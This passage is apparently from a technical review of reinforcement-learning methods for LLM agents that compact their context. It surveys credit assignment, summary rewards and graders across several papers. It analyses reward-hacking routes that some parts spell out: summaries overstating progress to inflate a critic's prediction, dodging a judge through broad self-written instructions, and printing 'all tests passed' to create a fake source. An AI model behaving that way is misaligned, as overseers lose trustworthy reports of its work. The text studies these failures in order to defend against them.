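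A developer can check for this by separately counting how often the agent does something undesirable, such as repeating an identical search, in last segments and in earlier ones. If the behavior becomes rarer only in last segments, the training isn't carrying over to earlier ones.

### Other influences on the result

Other parts of the training setup besides the segmentation rule also influenced the agent in *Traverse*. The trainer penalized runs that entered the last 5% of their turn budget and runs whose last segment approached the context limit. It also penalized formatting errors, invented tool names and repeated identical searches, and it gave a bonus for efficient parallel tool calls in correct runs. The context limit varied randomly between groups so that the agent would not learn to compact at one fixed length.

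Some of these signals affect compaction directly. An agent can avoid the context penalty by compacting, whether or not this helps it find the answer. The random limits may have helped keep compaction stable. *Traverse* used the same training settings for all three rules, but the amount of text used for training per run differed between them. It defines the penalties for the last segment and doesn't explain how they applied when the trainer used every segment.

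The comparison leaves out the token average and the constant divisor, which avoid the most uneven segment weights. It is therefore evidence against only two ways of training on every segment, not against whole-run training in general.

A trainer could also limit training compute to one segment per run without letting the agent choose which one. It could pick one of the run's $K$ segments at random, multiply that segment's contribution by $K$, and divide by a fixed constant. Averaged over the random picks, each token would contribute as much as under whole-run training with a constant divisor. This suggestion is untested. The updates would be noisier for runs with many segments, and early actions would still get credit or blame for a distant result.

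### What taking the choice away may cost

A designer could avoid these problems by having the software trigger compaction instead of the agent. *Traverse* tested this by compacting automatically when the context window was 90% full, with the same model writing summaries in the same format.

| | Automatic | Agent-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over three attempts | 54.95 | 65.23 |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 68.11 | 76.22 |
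| Median turn of the first compaction | 217 | 67 |
| Median tokens at the first compaction | 231,400 | 67,500 |
| Average turns per run | 112.2 | 217.7 |

The 10.3-point difference is large, but the agent's judgment may not account for all of it. The medians cover only runs that had a compaction. Since the average automatic run lasted only 112 turns, most probably ended without one. If so, the comparison is largely between compacting early and not compacting at all. The agent-triggered runs were also almost twice as long. Automatic compaction at about 67,000 tokens would be a better control. The model had also learned to work with a tool that the automatic version lacked.

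One successful run shows how good timing can help. The agent was looking for a Polish officer and had checked candidates one by one, but each failed some condition. It compacted its context, recording the rejected candidates and the reasons, then searched for all the conditions together and found the right man. A threshold can't respond to a stalled search, but a few chosen successes don't show how often the agent recognizes that its search has stalled.

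Three other papers compare agent-triggered and threshold-triggered methods. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent can open a separate context for a sub-task and later replace that work with a short message. *ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent tools to delete, summarize and store parts of its context. *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from CompactionRL, lets the agent compact its context and later query the original text. The scores are percentages.

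| Source | Test | Threshold | Agent | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 52.7 | 56.7 | Separate contexts for sub-tasks |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 55.0 | 56.4 | Same |
| Pan and colleagues | Four search benchmarks, first model | 36.3 | 38.3 | More tools, different training |
| | Four search benchmarks, second model | 49.1 | 50.1 | Same |
| Li and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus, no added training | 61.4 | 63.5 | Agent can recover discarded text |
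| | SWE-bench Verified, no added training | 48.0 | 50.8 | Same |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both agents started from the same model and trained with GRPO on the same data, with the same window size. The differences are six of 150 questions and seven of 500 coding tasks. Across the table, the agent-triggered method is ahead by 1 to 4 points. Taking the choice away therefore seems to lower scores, but probably by less than the 10 points in *Traverse*.

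### Rewarding the way an agent uses branches

In Sun and colleagues' system, the agent calls one tool to open a branch with instructions for a sub-task, and another to return to the main thread with a message about the outcome. The software then removes the branch's intermediate steps from the context. Each context holds 32,768 tokens, and a run can have up to ten branches.

Their training method, FoldGRPO, keeps every token that the model generated, in branches as well as in the main thread, and averages the loss over tokens. The baseline is the mean reward over runs. The call that opens a branch is therefore in the update and shares in the final result. An extra reward $Q_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of run $i$ encourages good use of branches:

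$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{\operatorname{clip}(R_i+Q_{i,t},\,0,\,1)-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

If the main thread takes up more than half of the context limit, $Q$ is −1 for every token in the main thread except those in turns that open a branch. If a judge model finds that the agent worked outside the sub-task, $Q$ is −0.2 for every token in the branch. Tokens in a failed tool call get −1, and all other tokens get 0.

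A failed run has $R_i=0$, and clipping keeps it at 0 after any penalty is subtracted, so the penalties affect only successful runs. Suppose half the runs in a group succeed. In a successful run whose main thread is too long, turns that open a branch get +1 and the rest of the main thread gets −1. Tokens in a branch get +1, or +0.6 if the agent strayed from its sub-task. In a failed run, every token gets −1, however well the agent used its branches. The agent therefore learns almost nothing about branches from the penalties on tasks it almost never solves.

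These penalties fail the marker-moving test by design, because a token's reward depends on whether it is in a branch. This gives the agent a reason to put long searches into branches. But the judge decides from the branch's instructions and the returned message, both of which the agent writes, so the agent could avoid the scope penalty by giving itself very broad instructions or by leaving unrelated work out of the message.

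| BrowseComp-Plus | Before training | GRPO | FoldGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.0% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Runs finished within the context limit | 80.6% | 73.8% | 93.5% |
| Tokens in the main thread | 12,195 | 22,285 | 7,752 |
| Branches per run | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Plain GRPO raised accuracy by almost 15 points in 50 training steps, and the agent kept using branches. So a shared final reward does not always cause the collapse seen in *Traverse*. Averaging over tokens instead of segments may be one reason, if plain GRPO also did this, but the models, tools and tasks differ too. A milder form of the same problem still appeared, as the main thread nearly doubled in length and fewer runs finished. On the coding tasks, the share of finished runs fell from 78.1% to 61.2% with GRPO and rose to 96.2% with FoldGRPO. FoldGRPO's extra rewards changed the agent's habits more than its coding accuracy,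 which was 56.4% with GRPO and 58.0% with FoldGRPO.

### Averaging over several continuations

Pan and colleagues address the noise in the final reward by averaging it over runs. Each edit to the context ends a segment, which they call a snapshot. The software starts with eight runs per question, then resumes from points just before selected context-management actions until it has 128 snapshots. An intermediate snapshot's reward is the average final reward of all the runs that pass through it. If five runs pass through a snapshot and three succeed, its reward is 0.6, whereas a single run would have given it 0 or 1.

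The choice to edit the context receives credit here, with less noise than in ordinary GRPO. On Qwen3-8B, this change to the reward raised the average score on four benchmarks from 67.4 to 69.4. The largest gain was 3.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where scores varied by about 1.5 points between repeated evaluations. GRPO with the same final reward for every snapshot also improved the model slightly, from 65.8 to 66.8.

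But the agent still affects the calculation by how many edits it makes. Each snapshot counts as a separate sample in both the group average and the loss, so the method fails the marker-moving test. A cap of eight snapshots per run limits the effect.

The agent's edits also influence where the extra sampling goes. The software scores actions higher if they change the context length by a large proportion or are followed by unusually uncertain text. Other things being equal, an edit that removes 90% of the context scores higher than one that removes 10%. This is sensible if large edits matter most, but it also lets an agent attract more exploration to a point by making a bigger edit there.

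### Does a separate baseline for summaries remove the credit?

A baseline that depends on the agent's choice can remove the credit for making that choice, as the derivation for truncated runs showed. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, appear to risk this, because they compute one average for runs with summaries and another for runs without. (Their method shares its name with the web-search method of Wu and colleagues, but is unrelated to it.)

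The model solves mathematics problems and sometimes writes a phrase such as "In summary" in its reasoning. All the earlier text stays in the context, so the summary creates no segment boundary. During training, the software removes such a phrase from some runs and inserts one in others, then lets the model continue. This produces comparable continuations with and without a summary.

Let $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of runs with a summary, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ those of runs without. The method adds two advantages. Comparing each run only with its own kind would remove the credit, but the paper describes the second term as a comparison between runs with and without summaries, so each run's reward $R$ enters both terms:

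$$\hat A=\frac{R-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}+\frac{R-\mu_n}{\sigma_n}=\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_s}+\frac{1}{\sigma_n}\Big)(R-b),\qquad b=\frac{\sigma_n\mu_s+\sigma_s\mu_n}{\sigma_s+\sigma_n}.$$

The right-hand side has a single baseline $b$ for all runs, so on this reading the choice to summarize still earns credit. If three of four runs with a summary are correct but only one of four without, then, ignoring bonuses, $b$ is 0.5 and the average advantage is +1.15 with a summary and −1.15 without. An implementer should keep both terms for every run, and needs a special rule for when all runs of one kind earn the same reward, because their standard deviation is then zero.

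The reward also includes a bonus, which creates a different problem. With $N_{\text{own}}$ summaries that the model started itself and $N_{\text{ins}}$ that the software inserted, it is

$$R_F=\frac{0.2\,N_{\text{own}}+0.05\,N_{\text{ins}}}{N_{\text{own}}+N_{\text{ins}}}.$$

The bonus is at most 0.2 per run, so writing many summaries doesn't increase it. The formula is undefined for a run without a summary, which presumably gets no bonus. Since a correct answer earns 1, a model that starts its own summary earns more on average even if summarizing lowers its chance of success by almost 20 percentage points. Suppose summaries don't affect accuracy and half of all answers are correct. The average advantage is then +0.4 with a summary and −0.4 without, so training encourages summaries even though they don't help.

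The separate averages seem to matter less than the sampling. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 37.6% with GRPO, 40.5% with the new sampling and an ordinary group average, and 41.6% with the full method. Algebraically, the two averages only change the shared baseline and the scale of the update, which may explain why they added only 1.1 points. If a designer used the same bonus for real compaction, the agent would have a reason to compact even when doing so loses useful context.

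### Teaching the timing without a task reward

Li and colleagues do not use advantages. Their agent can compact its earlier turns into a summary, while the software saves the original messages for later queries. A larger teacher model reviews two kinds of runs by a 9-billion-parameter student. In runs without the compaction tool, the teacher marks where compacting would have helped, for example when the student was repeating searches. In runs with the tool, it replaces premature compaction calls with a better action, such as opening another document or giving an answer. The student then continues from the corrected point.

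Training teaches the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position. The loss covers every token the student generated, including the compaction calls. There is no final reward to divide among segments, so the agent can't change an advantage or a baseline by moving the boundary between them.

Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 63.5% to 72.7%. The gains on a second search benchmark and SWE-bench Verified were about 2 points each. Training only to imitate successful runs by GPT-5.5 lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score slightly, to 62.3%. GPT-5.5 almost never used the compaction tool, partly because it could solve many of the tasks without it, so its runs contained few examples of compaction to learn from. Reinforcement learning would have the same problem if it started from a model that rarely compacts.

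The student learns the timing the teacher recommends, which may not be the timing that solves the most tasks. The teacher also has the correct answer when it reviews a run. Filters remove explanations that reveal the answer, but the teacher may still recommend stopping when an agent without the answer would have good reason to keep searching.

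## How to credit the summaries that carry a run forward

The timing of a compaction determines where a segment ends, and the summary determines what the agent can still see afterwards. When an agent calls a search engine, the engine writes the result. When it compacts its context, the agent itself writes the text that will stand in for its past. If it writes summary $m$ in context $h$, the next context is

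$$\tilde h=(\text{task},\ m,\ \text{recent turns}).$$

Every later action depends on $\tilde h$, as do the critic's prediction and the verdict of any judge that reads the agent's context. A summary can therefore change an update by making the agent act better or worse, which training should reward or penalize, or by making the same situation look better than it is.

### Should summaries have their own loss?

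In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent. They argue that summaries need different treatment from other actions for two reasons. They call the first gradient dilution. If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they get about 10% of the update, although much of the run depends on them. The second is that each update changes the summaries and hence the contexts the agent learns from, so poor summaries could lead to poor actions and then to worse summaries.

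Under the policy gradient for compacted runs, every summary token gets the full reward, so training pushes helpful summaries in the right direction, if slowly. Their small share of the update is therefore not an error in itself. Contexts also normally change with the policy. An agent that learns to search differently sees different results, and the policy gradient allows for this. PPO only approximates that gradient when it reuses a batch, and the approximation could get worse if a small change in the policy rewrites a whole context. The practical question is whether training becomes unstable.

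*FoldAct* computes one PPO loss for summary tokens and another for all other tokens, then adds them. A summary gets an extra reward of +0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded, and −0.2 if the agent wrote it before having any information to summarize. Each loss multiplies the probability ratios of its tokens within a turn and clips the product. At the start of an update, the gradient of that product is the sum of the tokens' ordinary gradients. If both kinds of token had the same advantage, the two losses would therefore add up to the usual update, and summaries would get their usual share of it. Separating the losses matters only because of the extra reward and the clipping, which is stricter for long summaries. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.02% more likely, the product is 1.22, which exceeds the maximum of 1.2 set by a clipping limit of 0.2.

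The agent still has some control over the extra reward. In a successful run, a careless summary earns the same +0.2 as a careful one, so the agent can increase its reward just by writing a summary.

A third loss penalizes differences between the agent's token probabilities in the compacted context and in the full history. To compute it, the trainer runs the tokens the agent already wrote through the model again, this time after the full history. Training stayed stable with this loss, but without it the agent started to write long, repetitive text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173. With the loss, exact matches rose from 26.7% to 29.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but barely changed on PopQA, going from 29.2% to 29.0%. The loss also slowed training from 98 to 934 seconds per step.

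Shao and colleagues do not test the separate losses on their own, so their experiments support the consistency loss but do not settle the dilution argument. CompactionRL provides better evidence that summaries need training, because its models improved little on command-line tasks when the trainer masked the summary tokens.

### Summaries that flatter the critic

Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 just before a compaction. The agent writes a summary that overstates its progress, the critic predicts 0.9 from the new context, and the run then fails. If the summary counts as one step and all later work as another, with $\gamma=1$, the prediction changes by +0.2 at the summary and −0.9 at the failure.

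| How the trainer computes the advantage | Summary | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| GAE over the whole run, λ = 0 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| GAE over the whole run, λ = 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.9 |
| GAE over the whole run, λ = 1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Final reward at the end of each segment, any λ | −0.7 | −0.9 |

With $\lambda=0$, the update reinforces the misleading summary and penalizes the later work for falling short of the prediction made after the summary. With $\lambda=1$, that prediction cancels out.

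In a real run, thousands of tokens may follow the summary. If the prediction stays at 0.9 until the run fails $L$ tokens later, the last summary token gets $0.2-0.9\lambda^L$. In run D, with four segments of 6,500 tokens, 19,500 tokens follow the first summary. With GAE over the whole run, CompactionRL's formula for $\lambda$ would give that summary's last token −0.35 if the response length in the formula means the whole run, but +0.08 if it means one segment.

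More generally, let $w=\lambda^L$. Suppose that an overstated summary raises the critic's prediction by $f$, compared with an honest one, and lowers the true chance of success by $d$. If the prediction stays constant until the end, the summary's average advantage changes by

$$(1-w)f-wd.$$

Flattering the critic is rewarded when this quantity is positive. In the example with run D, $w$ is 0.61 under the whole-run reading, so with $f=0.2$ an overstatement is rewarded as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than 13 percentage points. Under the one-segment reading, $w$ is 0.14, and the overstatement is rewarded however much damage it does. When $\lambda=1$, $w$ is 1, and flattery is never rewarded.

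A better critic solves only part of the problem, because it reads the compacted context and may have no way to check the summary. Suppose runs succeed 90% of the time after a true statement that all tests pass, and 30% of the time after a false one. If one statement in ten is false and the contexts look alike, even a perfectly trained critic predicts an 84% chance of success for both. A false statement therefore raises the critic's prediction until false statements become common.

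CompactionRL avoids this problem as a side effect. It places the final reward at the end of every segment, so the prediction from the new window never enters the summary's advantage. Its correction factor then shrinks the −0.7 but keeps it negative. A false claim early in the summary could still raise the critic's prediction while the agent is writing, but the critic still has the original record in its context then.

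GAE over the whole run treats segment markers more consistently, but it includes the critic's prediction for the new window in the summary's advantage. A designer who uses it should set $\lambda$ to 1 for the policy's advantages, or give the critic the full record during training. The condition on baselines allows the second option because the record is complete before the agent draws its next token. Methods that use a group average have no critic whose prediction a summary could inflate.

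There appears to be no published case of an agent learning to write summaries that raise its critic's prediction without improving the run's chance of success. A developer can check for this by comparing the prediction right after each summary with how often runs that continue from such summaries succeed. If the summaries that raise the prediction most do not lead to more successes, the critic is probably responding to the wording.

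### Rewarding a summary for preserving behavior

*RECAP* adds a reward that depends on the segment after the summary as well as on the final score. Its premise is that an agent with a good summary acts as it would have acted with the original context. It measures the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Write $x_k$ for everything that happened between the compaction and token $k$. The distortion caused by summary $m$ is

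$$D(m)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde h,x_k)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,x_k)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum covers the agent's tokens up to the next compaction or the end of the run. The trainer treats the probabilities under the original context $h$ as a fixed target.

The distortion depends on the weights through the summary and through the actions that follow it, so the product rule gives two terms:

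$$-\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[D(m)]=-\mathbb{E}\big[D(m)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(m\mid h)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla D(m)\big].$$

The term with $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(m\mid h)$ is an ordinary policy gradient with reward $-D(m)$ for the summary. The trainer's baseline is the average reward of summaries at the same position in the other runs of the same task, so a first summary, for example, is compared only with other first summaries.

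The term with $\nabla D(m)$ trains the actions after the summary. Each token $a_k$ gets the advantage

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h,x_k)}{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid\tilde h,x_k)}.$$

Suppose the agent repeats a search because the summary did not mention it. If the first token of that search has probability 0.2 given the summary and 0.02 given the original context, its advantage is ln(0.02/0.2) ≈ −2.3. The published update simplifies this term by ignoring how an action affects which later tokens the agent reaches. The trainer multiplies both signals by a small weight and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

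If the trainer sums the distortion over the next segment instead of averaging it, it would favor summaries that lead to short segments. At a distortion of 0.01 per token, the total would be 20 for a 2,000-token segment and 200 for a 20,000-token segment. An agent could then lower its penalty by giving up or compacting again. The definition in the main text uses a sum, but the pseudocode in the appendix takes the mean and also divides the advantages of the later actions by the segment's length.

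Using the mean distortion per token removes the direct penalty for length, but an agent could then improve its score by adding predictable text. If 100 important tokens have a distortion of 1 each and all others have none, the mean is 0.05 in a 2,000-token segment and 0.01 in a 10,000-token one. Moving the next boundary also changes the mean, so this part of the reward fails the marker-moving test. Here the software triggers compaction at a fixed length, which leaves the agent less room to lower the mean this way.

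The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window and at most three compactions. The table gives accuracy in percent and average summary length.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | Summary length | SWE-bench Verified | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the final reward only | 58.2 | 1,146 | 46.8 | 966 |
| With the reward for summaries | 56.7 | 1,788 | 47.9 | 917 |
| With the training of later actions | 60.3 | 468 | 47.1 | 557 |
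| With both | 62.8 | 709 | 51.1 | 1,003 |

The full method gained 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, or about seven of 150 questions, and 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 21 of 500 coding tasks. The agent also made fewer tool calls. Rewarding only the summaries lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus and made the summaries longer, so rewarding them for preserving behavior was not enough on its own. For comparison, GRPO in a 128,000-token window without compaction reached 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

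The coding result depends on the weight given to the distortion signals. At a weight of 0.03, accuracy was 51.1%, but at 0.1 and 0.3 it was 46.3% and 46.5%, both slightly below GRPO. The choice of 0.03 was based on 100 validation problems, where it beat a weight of 1 by one problem. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four weights beat GRPO.

A faithful summary also preserves bad habits. If the agent was stuck in a loop, distortion is lowest when the summary keeps the agent in the loop, even though compaction can be useful because it removes misleading text. The task reward has to counteract this incentive. Errors can also persist across several compactions, because the "original" context at the second compaction already contains the first summary, and the method rewards the second summary for preserving any mistake in the first. Distortion measured later isn't used to train the earlier summary.

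### Training a separate summarizer

A designer can have a separate model write the agent's summaries. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) train a summarizer for a second model, the solver, whose weights stay frozen. The solver reasons about a problem for 4,096 tokens and then writes eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens each, which the software stores. The summarizer writes eight candidate summaries of the reasoning. For each candidate, the trainer measures how likely the stored continuations are when the solver sees the summary instead of the full reasoning.

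The reward, called Delta-KL, uses the difference $\Delta_i(s)$ between the log-probability of continuation token $i$ with compacted text $s$ and with the full text. A plain average favored copying the end of the reasoning, since most of the next words depend on the last few sentences. Cao and Xie therefore weight each token by how much the copied ending falls short of the full text, $w_i=\max(0,-\Delta_i(s^{\text{tail}}))$. For one continuation, the reward is

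$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\min(\Delta_i(s),0)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose a token repeats an intermediate result from early in the reasoning. Its probability is 0.8 given the full text and 0.1 given only the ending, so its weight is 2.08. A token that is equally likely either way has weight zero, so the reward depends on information that the summary has to carry forward.

*RECAP* scores a summary on what the agent did after reading it. Cao and Xie instead score it on what the solver wrote before the summary existed, so the summarizer cannot make its test easier by steering the solver toward predictable text or a shorter segment.

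With 32,000 solver tokens per problem, the trained summarizer outperformed the untrained one in all nine settings, by 0.5 to 1.7 points on mathematics and 3.2 to 12 points on logic puzzles. The summaries also became more accurate, although the reward does not measure accuracy directly. On mathematics with 4-billion-parameter models, the share of summary items that were missing from the source or contradicted it fell from 29.5% to 6.8%. The tasks involved reasoning without tools, so the result may not carry over to agents that change files or accounts.

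In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test how well a summary helps a model restore missing text. The software divides an old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and removes a random half of them. A frozen model tries to restore the missing blocks from the summary and the remaining text, and a judge model compares the result with the original. The 2-billion-parameter summarizer gets a higher reward if the result recovers the missing content without inventing any, and a small penalty for length. The summarizer is not given the choice of blocks in advance, so it has to cover the whole history.

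With this summarizer, a 35-billion-parameter agent solved 59% of SWE-bench Verified and scored 0.48 on the web-search test DeepSearchQA, compared with 56% and 0.44 when it used its own summaries. With the full history it reached 63% and 0.52. A version of the summarizer trained on a judge's direct ratings of each summary reached only 54% and 0.41. Testing what a summary preserves thus worked better than having a judge rate its overall quality. But the reconstruction test gives trivial details the same credit as facts the agent will need.

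Neither reward depends on whether the task succeeds, so neither encourages the summarizer to exaggerate progress. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with reinforcement learning while a separate summarizer condensed the history. These agents scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 65% when agents wrote their own summaries, but 0.55 compared with 0.57 on DeepSearchQA. Using a separate summarizer therefore need not lower performance much.

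The agent still writes much of the history that the summarizer condenses. If it wrongly states in its reasoning that a bug is fixed, a faithful summary will repeat the error. Cao and Xie saw such an error persist in a competing method, in which the solver writes notes for its next attempt. On number puzzles, the solver wrongly concluded that no solution existed, and its notes carried that conclusion into later attempts.

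### Removing claims without a source

Another approach is to check each claim in a summary against the environment's output. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. Only 3.4% of the entries that recorded exact names and numbers lacked a source in the environment's output or the previous summary, compared with 67.7% of open to-do items.

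In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in its summary. The environment's output supported four of these entries, contradicted three and did not support the other 22. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded this as an instruction to send "the movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. Language models produced these counts by following a written protocol, and the counts do not prove that each run would have succeeded without the entry.

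Their filter splits a summary into entries, retrieves related passages from the tool outputs, and uses a small judge model to check whether each entry has a source. Software then deletes the entries without one and leaves the rest unchanged. On two benchmarks with two agent models, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average accuracy rose in three of the four settings and fell by one point in the other. Using the same model to write and judge the summary gave worse results than no filter in three of the four settings.

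Min and Chen did not train the agent. If the filter were used in reinforcement learning, the agent would still control which supported facts to include. It could also create a source, for example by running a command that prints "all tests passed". Since the previous summary counts as a source, a false claim that gets past the filter once has support at every later compaction. In Min and Chen's data, supported entries were also only slightly more likely to be correct than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%).

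### Crediting the turns that the agent selects

In *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short finding after every turn, and the software stores it with the turn number. When the context is full, the agent selects up to eight earlier findings to keep, and the software adds the latest three turns. The trainer can use the turn number to trace each finding back to the search that produced it.

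The trainer uses these links to assign credit. In a run with a positive advantage, it reinforces the last segment, the turns whose findings are in the final context, those findings, and the tokens in which the agent made its selections. It gives other tokens no credit and excludes runs with a negative advantage from the update.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method scored 43.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 36.1% for SUPO and 28.9% for GRPO without compaction. At the end of training, its runs averaged 45 turns, while SUPO's averaged 62. Without the selective credit, accuracy fell and runs became longer.

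The bias arises because the agent selects which of its own actions can receive credit. Ignoring failed runs does not cause it, since with rewards of 0 and 1 that resembles using the raw reward without a baseline. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between searching again and checking an existing result, and either choice leads to success half the time. If it always selects the search turns for credit and never the checks, only searching is reinforced. With an advantage of +1 for a success, the average push on the model's raw score for searching is +0.125, when it should be zero.

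A check that rules out a wrong answer may be essential to a run even if it isn't worth keeping in the context. Xie and colleagues accept this distortion to reduce noise, and the gain in accuracy suggests that the trade-off was worthwhile on search tasks. It is riskier for coding agents, because an edit keeps its effect even if the agent never selects the turn where it made the edit.

### What a grader should read

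Some trainers use a judge model to decide whether a run succeeded or deserves a penalty. If the judge reads only the compacted context, it relies on the agent's own account of what happened. In one of Min and Chen's failed runs, the agent had to add up payments to roommates. Its summary recorded $531 for one of them, although the environment had returned a different amount, and the agent used the wrong figure in its total. A judge that read only the summary would find the total consistent, because detecting the error requires the original transactions.

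The judge that Sun and colleagues use to penalize work outside a sub-task has the same weakness. None of these papers compares the same grader's scores on the compacted context and on the full record, so the size of the effect on training is unknown. The case for showing the grader the full record rests on examples like this one and on the incentive. If a favorable summary raises the grade, training will reinforce favorable summaries, true or not.

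A full record may be too long for one judge to read. Min and Chen retrieve passages for each claim, which kept nearly all of their judge's requests within 32,000 tokens. But this only checks claims that are in the summary, so it would miss a failed test that the agent left out. A grader also needs to go through the record in parts and list important events, such as errors and changes to files, before it sees the summary.

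The software should store the record where the agent can't edit it and label who produced each part. It should keep each command next to its output, so that a grader can distinguish a test result from a line the agent printed. Where possible, the final reward should be based on the state of the environment instead of any text about it. In *RECAP*'s coding experiments, for example, the software applies the agent's patch in a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there, so nothing in a summary can change the score directly.
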